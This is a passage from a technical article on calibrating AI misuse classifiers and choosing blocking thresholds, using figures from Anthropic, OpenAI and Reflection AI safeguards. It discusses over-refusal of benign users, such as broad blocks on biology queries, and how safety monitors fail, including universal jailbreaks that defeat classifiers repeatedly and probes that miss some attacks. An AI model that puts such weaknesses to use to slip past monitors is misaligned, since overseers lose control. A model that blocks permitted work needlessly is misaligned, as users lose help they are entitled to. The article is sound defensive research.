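| Highest flags | 500 | 500 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Other flags | 4,590 | 918 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,994,910 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,995 | 0 |

The weight is the number of exchanges that each label represents. Of the 2,418 labelled exchanges, 58 are violations, so the unweighted estimate is 2.4%, about 2,400 times the true prevalence. The weighted estimate is 90 violations a day. It leaves out the ten that the classifier missed, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges had only about a 0.1% chance of including one of them. Including one would have raised the estimate by almost 10,000. Finding none in 1,000 shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, so there could still be up to about 30,000 missed violations a day. It is better to use most of the low-score labels just below the threshold, where missed violations are more likely.

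Sampling by score doesn't distort the violation rate at any one score, because all exchanges with that score have the same chance of selection. The weights matter when the operator combines results across scores, for instance to estimate prevalence or calibration error.

Very unequal weights make a sample less informative. The effective sample size is roughly

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

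The largest weight in Rafe and Das's sample was 189 times the smallest, and their 2,416 usable labels carried about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

### How many labels to collect

To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / e)²

| Quantity | Expected value | Margin | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.01 points (a fifth of the rate) | 192,000 benign exchanges |
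| Violation rate in a score band | 2% | 0.5 points | 3,000 exchanges from the band |
| Violation rate in a score band | 10% | 2 points | 860 exchanges from the band |
| Recall | 90% | 5 points | 140 violations |

For rare events, the precision of an estimated rate depends more on the number of events than on the size of the sample. Measuring any small rate to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence takes about 96 events ((1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96). At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, getting 96 false positives takes about 192,000 benign exchanges.

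Reviewers don't have to read all 192,000 exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, an unlabelled sample of that size contains about two violations, so the operator can treat the sample as benign and have reviewers read only the 98 or so exchanges that the classifier flags. The 3,000 exchanges in the second row all need labels. Rafe and Das's coders took a median of 7.4 seconds per judgment, and at that rate 3,000 labels would take about six hours. If the exchanges were long technical conversations that took two minutes each, the labelling would take 100 hours.

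Recall is the hardest to measure, because finding 140 violations would take a random sample of 14 million exchanges. The formula also assumes independent labels and becomes unreliable when there are only a few events. An exact binomial interval is safer in that case.

### Fitting the function

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods. Platt scaling starts from the classifier's logit z and fits two numbers, a and b:

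p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

The first number, a, stretches or compresses the scores, and the second, b, shifts them all up or down. The usual way to choose them is to minimise log loss on the labelled sample. Suppose violations make up 1.8% of exchanges with a logit of 3.5 and 12% of those with a logit of 7. Setting a to 0.57 and b to −6 fits both groups. The raw scores of 0.97 and 0.9991 then become 0.018 and 0.12, and an exchange with a logit of 5.25, halfway between the two, gets 0.047.

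Temperature scaling, the method Hu used, is the same formula with b fixed at 0 and a written as 1/T. It needs only one fitted number, but a logit of 0 always gives a probability of 0.5, so a score above 0.5 can never fall below it. No temperature can turn the example service's 0.97 into 0.018. This limitation did not show up in Hu's tests because the test data was balanced.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports that, after temperature scaling, image classifiers' average predictions differed systematically from the true share of each class. Adding a shift for each class to temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference. With only two classes, this method is Platt scaling.

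Binning replaces every score in a range with the share of violations observed in that range. In isotonic regression, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the data determine the edges of the bins. The method finds the function m that minimises

Σ (m(score) − y)²

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and m may never decrease as the score rises. For example, four groups of 100 exchanges, from lowest to highest score, contain 1, 4, 2 and 9 violations. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and returns 1%, 3%, 3% and 9%. Exchanges in the merged groups now tie, so reviewers should keep using the original scores to order them. If the lowest group had contained no violations, its probability would be exactly zero, which is dangerous in a calculation of expected harm.

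| Method | What it fits | Approximate data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few dozen violations | Can't move a score across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | At least 20 violations, preferably many more | Assumes a straight line between the logit and the true log-odds |
| Binning | One rate per bin | 60 to 100 violations per bin | Probabilities jump at the edges |
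| Isotonic regression | The rates and the edges | Hundreds of violations | Creates ties and can fit noise |

Rafe and Das used this minimum of 20. On their pooled data, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error as much as Platt scaling, but it left the probabilities somewhat too extreme. Platt scaling is the better default when there are few violations. An operator with thousands of violations can try both methods and keep the one with the lower log loss on new data.

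### Checking the result on new data

The operator has to test the fitted function on labels that weren't used to fit it. A binned function tested on the data used to fit it, with the same bins, has a calibration error of exactly zero, however small the sample.

All exchanges from one user should go into the same part of the split, because someone may send 40 versions of one prompt, and a function fitted to 20 of them will look good on the other 20. Rafe and Das kept all judgments about one crash account together for the same reason. They also fitted a separate Platt function for each question with enough positive examples. The median calibration error fell from 0.0261 to 0.0034, but the error for the question about vehicle defects rose slightly.

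#### Languages, user groups and harm categories

Suppose that 30% of exchanges scored 0.3 are violations. Three-quarters of these exchanges are in English, and 20% of those are violations. The rest are in other languages, and 60% of those are violations. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too high for English exchanges and too low for the rest. An operator who blocks only scores above 0.4 would let through all of these non-English exchanges, although most of them are violations.

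A separate function for each language would fix this example, but it wouldn't account for differences between harm categories or types of account. Measuring one score band with 3,000 labels for each combination of ten languages and eight harm categories would take 240,000 labels.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every one of a large set of groups, including groups that overlap. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses to approximate this on hundreds of production models. Earlier methods required engineers to list the groups to protect, which many at Meta struggled to do. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country, and searches for the groups itself.

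MCGrad corrects the classifier's probabilities with decision trees, which split cases by their features. The trees receive the features and the classifier's current probability, and learn where that probability is too high or too low. MCGrad adds their correction to the logit, then trains new trees on the corrected probabilities, because correcting one group's probabilities can make another group's worse. It stops when log loss on held-out data stops improving. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores.

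Meta had already applied Platt scaling to 27 of the models, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them in live comparisons. On another platform with 120 models, MCGrad reduced the expected calibration error for 86% of them and improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 76.7%. It can improve the precision-recall curve because it can correct two cases with the same score differently, which changes how cases are ranked. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst group's calibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression was slightly better calibrated overall.

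These results may not hold for a misuse classifier. Tax and colleagues didn't test MCGrad on text or images, and they warn that it can make scores worse after the data change. Some production models got worse, mostly because engineers had specified the training and test sets inconsistently. A correction based on country could also be unfair, because it could block one user and allow another who typed the same words. An operator can check calibration by country without using country in the score.

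Small groups often look miscalibrated by chance. Tax and colleagues handle this by dividing a group's calibration error by the error a calibrated model would typically show on a group of that size. An error of 0.05 might be 20 times the typical error for a large group, which is strong evidence of miscalibration, but only twice the typical error for a small group, where it could easily be noise.

### Correcting for prevalence

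An operator without labels from live traffic may still have scores that are calibrated on a test set with a different share of violations. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (live prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives an input a score of 0.9. The score means odds of 9 to 1, and the prevalence odds in the training set are 1. If only one in 100,000 live inputs is positive, the new odds are 9 × 1/99,999, or about 0.00009. The probability that the input is positive falls from 90% to 0.009%.

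The scores have to be calibrated on the old data before the operator applies the correction. At the example service, the correction turns a raw score of 0.97 into 0.03%, but 1.8% of flagged exchanges are violations. The error arises because the raw score is too low. On a balanced set with the same recall and false-positive rate, 99.94% of flagged exchanges would be violations, and correcting 0.9994 gives about 1.8%. The difference between 0.97 and 0.9994 looks minor on a reliability diagram, but it changes the corrected probability by a factor of more than 50.

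The correction also assumes that only the mix has changed, so that violations and benign exchanges in live traffic each resemble those in the old data. Safety datasets often break this assumption. Developers may fill the benign half with borderline requests, which are much rarer among real benign exchanges. The corrected probability of a borderline exchange will then be too low. Violations written by a company's own testers may also look nothing like those of real attackers.

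An operator who fitted the function on a properly weighted sample of live traffic should skip this step, because the resulting probabilities already reflect the live prevalence. Correcting them again would make them far too small.

#### When the live prevalence is unknown

Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data, using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The operator starts with the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a simulation with a classifier trained on balanced data, EM estimated a prevalence of 14.7% when the true prevalence was 10%. Correcting the scores with that estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence.

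Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood that EM maximises has no local maxima below the global maximum. They also found that EM outperformed newer methods when the scores were first calibrated with a shift term. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes this combination as the best-performing method.

None of this makes EM suitable for very rare misuse. An error a thousandth the size of the one in the simulation would be almost five times a prevalence of one in 100,000. An older method has the same weakness. It solves for prevalence from the flag rate:

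prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This calculation gives the correct answer of 100 violations a day when the figures for the example service are exact. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.049% when it is 0.05%, the calculation gives about 210. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 2% of its value would take 19 million benign exchanges. Labelling a few thousand flagged exchanges takes far less work and gives their violation rate directly.

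#### Adjusting a guard model without labels

Liu and colleagues tested a shortcut called contextual calibration, which measures a guard model's bias by giving it a blank input. The operator then divides each label's probability by the probability the model gave that label for the blank input. When the models classified prompts, this cut Llama Guard's average calibration error from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

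WildGuard's result isn't surprising, because it rated a blank prompt 99.5% likely to be safe. Dividing each probability by its blank-prompt value and rescaling the results to add up to 1 multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. A preference for "safe" is reasonable on a service where violations are rare, so removing it there moves the scores in the wrong direction.

### Confidence that a model states in words

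Some providers hide token probabilities. Hu, for example, could get only a verdict and a written confidence rating from GPT-5.4-mini. An operator without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state the chance of a violation as a number from 0 to 100, then treat the answer as an uncalibrated score.

Stated probabilities can be accurate without adjustment, but this depends on the model. Rafe and Das gave two frontier models the same criteria and crash accounts as Jev and asked each for a probability. GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was 0.0027, about a tenth of Claude Fable 5.1's 0.0282, but Claude gave better verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.967 against 0.885. An operator therefore has to test the probabilities it gets from the model and prompt it plans to use.

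Hu's models rated confidence in their verdict from 1 to 10, so a 9 could accompany either "flag" or "do not flag". The operator can put both verdicts on a single scale by counting a 9 for "flag" as +9 and a 9 for "do not flag" as −9. Binning or isotonic regression can then assign a probability to each of the 20 levels. Hu also asked each model five times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence, but this was worse at identifying errors than token probabilities were.

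Coarse scales are a particular problem for rare harms, as Jev's 0.01 minimum showed. Rafe and Das prove that if a model's smallest non-zero probability is δ and the prevalence is π, the model can be calibrated only if it returns exactly zero for at least 1 − π/δ of cases. With steps of 0.01 and a prevalence of one in 100,000, it would have to return zero for at least 99.9% of exchanges. Fitting a function to the stated numbers avoids this limit because the function can assign any probability to the lowest level, but it can't separate the millions of exchanges that share that level.

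### When to use bands instead

An operator should not try to produce a calibrated probability for a harm with almost no confirmed cases. For questions with fewer than 20 positive examples, Rafe and Das calibrated scores with one function fitted to all their questions, but this assumes that the model errs in the same way on each. Using harassment labels to calibrate a score for help with pathogens, for example, would be hard to defend.

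Invented test cases can't show how common violations are, because the developer decides how many to write. They can show roughly how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a violation than a benign exchange. If the ratio is 1,800, as at the example service, a flagged exchange has about a 1.8% chance of being a violation at a prevalence of one in 100,000, and a 0.018% chance at one in 10 million. If the operator would take the same action at both probabilities, it can act on the range. Otherwise, it can choose a threshold that keeps false positives within a set limit and divide the flagged exchanges into bands by how rare their scores are in benign traffic. "High" might mean a score that only one benign exchange in 100,000 reaches. Anyone with a large enough benign sample can check that claim, and it doesn't depend on how common violations are.

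Bands also make sense when reviewers can't agree on what the policy prohibits, or when the developer replaces the classifier faster than the team can label its output. In either case, the operator should keep the raw scores and every confirmed violation. If cases accumulate, the team can rescore them with the current classifier and try calibrating again.

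## Setting thresholds for automatic blocking

When a system blocks without human review, its threshold determines how much misuse gets through and how many ordinary users don't get an answer. Developers usually fix one of these and measure the other. They may cap the share of all traffic or of benign cases that the system flags, minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, or aim for high recall and accept more false alarms.

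### Capping the share of ordinary traffic

For the earlier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic capped the flag rate at 0.1% of WildChat. This assumes that a 0.1% refusal rate is acceptable, and a useless classifier would meet the cap as easily as a good one.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and paid people to attack each one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

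| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

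The three earlier systems all refused less production traffic than the 0.1% target, and one refused twice as much as another. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of real traffic, it could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks. An operator can measure the refusal rate before launch with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but doesn't act on it. Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate this way.

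At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 50 requests a day would have one refused about every 40 days, although people who ask scientific questions would probably have more refused. The rate also includes correct refusals, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Correct refusals add very little to the rate if misuse is rare, but they could add a lot during a sustained attack.

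The attack results are encouraging but don't establish that the final system is the most robust. At the first system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the payments to attackers also changed between some of the tests. The number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure the system's recall, because that number depends on the attackers' skill and effort.

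### Capping the share of difficult benign cases

The AI company Reflection AI used a harder benign sample and a looser limit. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the internal activations of the company's Beam model and gives a harm score after every token. The company set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of challenging benign traces, which are records of whole sessions with an AI agent. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations) in the test data. Kimi K3, a language model that read the same text, caught 72.7%.

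The probe needs two thresholds because benign requests and benign responses have different scores. Alfano and colleagues first found the thresholds that would flag 5% of benign request chunks and 5% of benign response chunks. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged no more than 5% of whole benign traces. Using traces makes sense because one false alarm can interrupt a long, otherwise harmless session.

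The 93.1% recall is a share of harmful chunks, while the 5% limit applies to benign traces, so the two figures can't be combined in the formula for precision. The recall figure also leaves out ambiguous chunks, because a language model supplied the labels and left a chunk unlabelled when its answers to a series of policy questions didn't lead to a single verdict.

The same limit on validation data led to very different results on other data. The table shows results for the probe, another probe design and Kimi K3 at the 5% setting. The cybersecurity requests come from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, and the coding sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of real software work.

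| Classifier | Harmful cybersecurity requests caught | Benign cybersecurity requests flagged | Ordinary coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 78.7% | 5.73% | 0.56% |
| Attention probe | 81.1% | 6.27% | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.93% | 0.03% |

Reflection AI's probe flagged about a tenth as many ordinary coding sessions as difficult benign traces, for which the rate on test data was 5.44%. A 5% limit on hard cases can therefore be compatible with a low false-positive rate in normal use. But the attention probe flagged nearly three times as many coding sessions at the same nominal setting. A developer who tests only hard cases could choose a classifier that causes far more trouble for ordinary users. (Kimi K3 judged whole coding sessions with a separate threshold, so its 0.03% isn't directly comparable.)

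Even a false positive rate of 0.56% is high for automatic blocking. If one session in 100,000 involves misuse, the probe would interrupt about 560 harmless sessions for each harmful one, assuming it caught every harmful session. That rate is more suitable for a system that sends flagged sessions to another check.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When they counted flagged attacks as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so one who could see its decisions might succeed more often.

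### Recovering the cost ratio behind a threshold

Another way to choose a threshold is to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, giving the greatest weight to false positives on benign requests unrelated to cybersecurity. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

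loss = w_F × false-positive rate + w_M × miss rate

Suppose the weight on false positives, w_F, is 50 and the weight on misses, w_M, is 5. Blocking one more kind of exchange, x, adds 50 × P(x | benign) to the loss and removes 5 × P(x | violation). Blocking x therefore reduces the loss if

P(x | violation) / P(x | benign) > 50 / 5 = 10

The system should therefore block an exchange if its likelihood ratio is above 10.

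Under these weights, one miss counts as far worse than one false block, although they appear to put users' convenience ahead of safety. This is because the weights apply to rates, and benign exchanges vastly outnumber violations. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, an exchange with a likelihood ratio of 10 has odds of 10 to 99,999, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance, of being a violation. Blocking exchanges at that ratio stops one violation for about every 10,000 benign exchanges blocked, so a developer who does this is treating one miss as equal to about 10,000 false blocks.

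In general, combining Bayes' rule with the cost-based threshold gives

C_miss / C_false = (1 − π) / (π × likelihood ratio at the threshold)

At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the same weights imply accepting only about 100 false blocks to stop one harmful request, rather than 10,000. The developer hasn't changed the threshold, but the classifier now stops a hundred times as many harmful requests for each false block. Anyone who chooses weights for error rates should therefore do this calculation for a plausible range of prevalences. Ten thousand false blocks may be acceptable to stop an attack on a power grid, but not to stop a minor breach of policy.

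#### Estimating the ratio from two thresholds

A developer who chose a threshold in some other way can work out the ratio it implies by comparing that threshold with a slightly different one. Suppose the example service, which has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, lowers its threshold, raising recall to 92% and the false-positive rate to 0.10%. The likelihood ratio for the newly flagged exchanges is then 0.02/0.0005, or 40.

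Each day the service would block about 5,000 more benign exchanges and stop two more violations. An operator who makes this change is treating a miss as at least 2,500 times as bad as a false block. The original flags average only about 56 false blocks per violation stopped (5,000 for 90), so an operator who looks only at that average won't notice how few more violations the change stops.

The results from Alfano and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. On the CyberSecEval requests, moving their probe from its 1% setting to its 5% setting raised recall from 67.6% to 78.7% and the share of benign requests flagged from 2.00% to 5.73%. The likelihood ratio for the additional flags is 11.1/3.73, or about 3. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, choosing the 5% setting would imply that a miss is as bad as about 34,000 false flags.

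That estimate assumes all benign traffic is as hard to classify as the benchmark's requests. On ordinary coding sessions, the same change raised the false-positive rate from 0.09% to 0.56%. Using that increase gives a likelihood ratio of about 24, which implies about 4,200 false flags for each additional true positive. Both figures are rough because they mix requests with sessions, but the choice of benign sample changes them by a factor of eight.

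When a developer sets its threshold by flag rate, as Anthropic does, the most direct way to estimate how it weighs misses against false blocks is to label exchanges that score just above the threshold. If 1 in 500 of them is a violation, the developer is treating a miss as about 500 times as bad as a false block. If reviewers find no violations among 3,000 such exchanges, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, so the developer is probably treating a miss as at least 1,000 times as bad.

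#### The cost of one miss

The harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm also depends on how much an attacker gains from a single miss. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 argues that serious misuse in biology would probably require repeated help with specific problems, and that serious cyberattacks require dozens to hundreds of turns. If so, one missed message does much less harm than a completed attack, and frequent blocks could make an attack impractical even if some messages get through.

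A developer shouldn't assume that missing one harmful message matters little just because an attack has many steps, since one technique may defeat the classifier every time. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful messages would almost never miss 20 in a row if its errors were independent. But a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests, makes the errors occur together. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the techniques the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

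### How a cascade divides the decision

A cascade has at least two thresholds. The first stage's threshold determines how many exchanges go on to a check that uses more compute, and only the final threshold determines what the user sees. Anthropic could therefore set its probe's threshold low, and fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe escalated ended in a refusal.

Any violation that the first stage doesn't escalate is lost:

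system recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on escalated violations

If the first stage escalates 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second stage alone can't raise the total above 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in their cascade of two language models to catch the vast majority of examples from internal attacks. They set the second threshold separately, so that the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone.

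The cost of the checks is

cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In that cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

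#### Combining the stages' scores

Anthropic's final system combines the probe's logit, weighted at 0.55, with the second classifier's, weighted at 0.45. Suppose the threshold is 3. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of 2 give a combined score of 3.1, so the system refuses. If the two scores are reversed, the combined score is 2.9 and the system allows the exchange.

The sum of two classifiers' scores only has to rank exchanges better than either score does alone, even though it isn't a probability. Adding the scores works best if the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's and an external classifier's rankings of attacks than between the rankings of two external classifiers.

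The experiments on combining classifiers used the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This makes the reported result somewhat optimistic, because the weights could fit peculiarities of those examples. The problem is probably small for the combination of the probe and the external classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

Kramár and colleagues use a different kind of cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone. When violations are very rare, however, blocking on the probe's score alone saves little computing, because few exchanges score high enough to be blocked. It would usually be better to send those exchanges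 to the language model too, unless it is likely to reverse the probe's correct decisions.

#### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

In OpenAI's cascades, a fast classifier first identifies whether content relates to biology. A reasoning model then assigns the content to a category in a threat taxonomy, if one applies. The GPT-5 system card reports recall and precision for both stages.

| Stage | What it has to identify | Recall | Precision |
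|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or risky dual-use help, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall over precision. Low precision mainly leads to unnecessary checks in the topic classifier, but in the reasoning monitor it leads to legitimate work being blocked. The test included borderline cases as well as jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, so the monitor's recall should be higher on easier violations.

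The precision of 64.7% means the monitor made about 55 false flags for every 100 correct ones, but the false-positive rate also depends on the share of test examples that were harmful. If half were harmful, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, and if a tenth were harmful, it flagged about 5%. An outsider needs that share to tell which figure is closer to the actual rate, and needs a separate test on ordinary traffic to estimate how many users the monitor affects.

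The later card for GPT-5.6 reports recall for the complete cascade but no precision.

| Domain | Prompts | Model outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the output, checking both helps much more in biology than in cybersecurity. If the two cyber checks made independent errors, they would together catch about 95%. The actual figure of 80.6% suggests that they usually miss the same conversations, so lowering one threshold may achieve more than adding another similar check.

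OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same basic design and reports an outside test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of the model together with its safeguards. The combination refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Judging the change requires both figures, but neither measures the effect of the monitor's threshold alone, because the model itself also refuses requests.

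### Refusing, rerouting and escalating

A false alarm harms a user less if the system does something milder than refuse, so the threshold for a milder action can be lower. Escalating to another automated check may take only a little computing time and delay the response briefly. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI uses classifiers on the model's activations to pause a response in some higher-risk uses. A separate check then either blocks the response or lets it continue.

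Rerouting sends a request to a less capable model. When a safety classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Claude Opus 5. A student asking about cell biology still gets an answer, while someone seeking dangerous help gets less than Fable 5 could provide. But for a professional biologist who needs Fable 5's abilities, rerouting may be almost as bad as a refusal.

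A numerical example shows how these actions can lead to different thresholds. Suppose refusing a benign request costs 1 unit, and allowing a violation costs 1,000. Rerouting costs a benign user 0.2, and the weaker model prevents 80% of the harm. If p is the probability of a violation, rerouting is better than allowing when

p × 800 > (1 − p) × 0.2

This is true when p is above about 1 in 4,000. Refusing prevents the remaining 200 units of harm but costs a benign user another 0.8, so it is better than rerouting when

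p × 200 > (1 − p) × 0.8

This puts the threshold for refusal at about 1 in 250.

For escalation, suppose the second check costs 0.001 and leads the system to refuse 90% of escalated violations and 1% of escalated benign requests. Compared with allowing the request, escalation is worthwhile when

p × 900 > (1 − p) × 0.01 + 0.001

| Choice | Probability at which the first action becomes better |
|---|---|
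| Escalate instead of allowing | About 1 in 82,000 |
| Reroute instead of allowing | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Refuse instead of allowing, if rerouting isn't available | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Refuse instead of rerouting | About 1 in 250 |

Under these assumptions, the threshold for escalation is less than one-eightieth of the threshold for outright refusal. The result depends heavily on the weaker model. If that model prevents only half of the harm, the range of probabilities in which rerouting is the best of the three direct actions narrows to between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 625. The developer therefore has to test how much dangerous help the weaker model gives, and test again after replacing either model.

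Anthropic reroutes individual requests, so a false alarm needn't affect the user's other work. Moving a whole account to a weaker model can affect all of it and should require stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company used to move suspicious users of GPT-5.3 Codex to a model with weaker cyber abilities. With GPT-5.4, it stopped doing this for cyber uses and began blocking individual messages for some products and customers. It also set account-level thresholds that can trigger human review.

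#### Using different thresholds for different accounts

The same cost ratio can justify different likelihood-ratio thresholds for different groups of users. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block and one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, a system should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 100. If one exchange in 1,000 is a violation in some group of accounts, the threshold for that group falls to about 1.

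Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses most dual-use cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, even though it would normally allow them. OpenAI relaxes the restrictions for verified defenders. Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, was 2.4% with standard access and 92% with a program called Daybreak Blue.

Both changes make sense in principle, but they require good evidence about accounts. If earlier false alarms put an account in the high-risk group, the system may keep refusing its legitimate requests. A trusted account can be stolen or used outside its approved purpose, so it still needs monitoring.

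### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for benign and low-risk requests that it blocks because they are close to more dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for previous models. The classifiers distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
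| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing cryptographic protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, security training | Allow, with some false alarms |

The margin lowers the threshold to reduce missed violations, while the statistical margin that Tong and colleagues recommend raises it to limit false positives. An operator that wants both protections may find that they conflict. It then has to improve how well the classifier separates violations from acceptable content, or relax one of its limits.

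Penetration testing also shows why a threshold can't settle every case. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the user has permission to test the system. If the classifier receives only the text, no cut-off on its score can separate these cases. Information about the user or their authorisation may help more than further tuning.

#### Changing the classifier and the policy

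Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the broad block let the company release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that describe allowed and restricted content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could then help users with everyday health questions, laboratory results and biology education. Requests that Anthropic considers dual use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5.

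Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but it would probably have missed more dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 10,000 benign requests and caught 99 of 100 dangerous ones. With a higher threshold, it might reroute only 1,500 benign requests but catch only 80 dangerous ones. A retrained classifier might also reroute 1,500 benign requests but still catch 98 dangerous ones. Both changes cut benign fallbacks by 85%, so that figure alone can't show whether the developer raised the threshold or retrained the classifier.

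Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but its announcement does not report recall before or after the change. The rules also changed, so some requests that counted as correct fallbacks at launch may now count as false positives. To separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the new rules, a developer can label one set of requests under the new rules, score it with both classifiers, and compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

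### What outsiders need to judge a threshold

Since a cut-off means little without its error rates, a developer who wants others to be able to judge its choice should publish:

- **The action and the unit.** Outsiders need to know whether crossing the threshold causes a refusal, a reroute or another check, and whether the figures count messages, exchanges, sessions or accounts.
- **The flag rate on live traffic.** This should cover each stage of a cascade and state how many flags affect users. Separate rates for groups such as scientists and security professionals would show who bears most of the cost.
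- **The false-positive rate.** The developer should describe the benign sample, give its size and report ordinary and difficult cases separately.
- **Recall on harmful cases.** The report should explain where the cases came from, who labelled them, how many it excluded as ambiguous, and whether attackers could adapt to the classifier.
- **The share of violations just above the threshold.** A labelled sample from live traffic is best. If there are too few violations to estimate the share, the developer can publish the upper limit.
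- **The assumed prevalence and cost ratio.** A range is enough if the true values are uncertain. Results at one slightly higher and one slightly lower threshold would let outsiders check what each change gains and costs.
- **The versions and dates.** When the numbers change, the developer should say whether it changed the threshold, the classifier, the policy or the main model.

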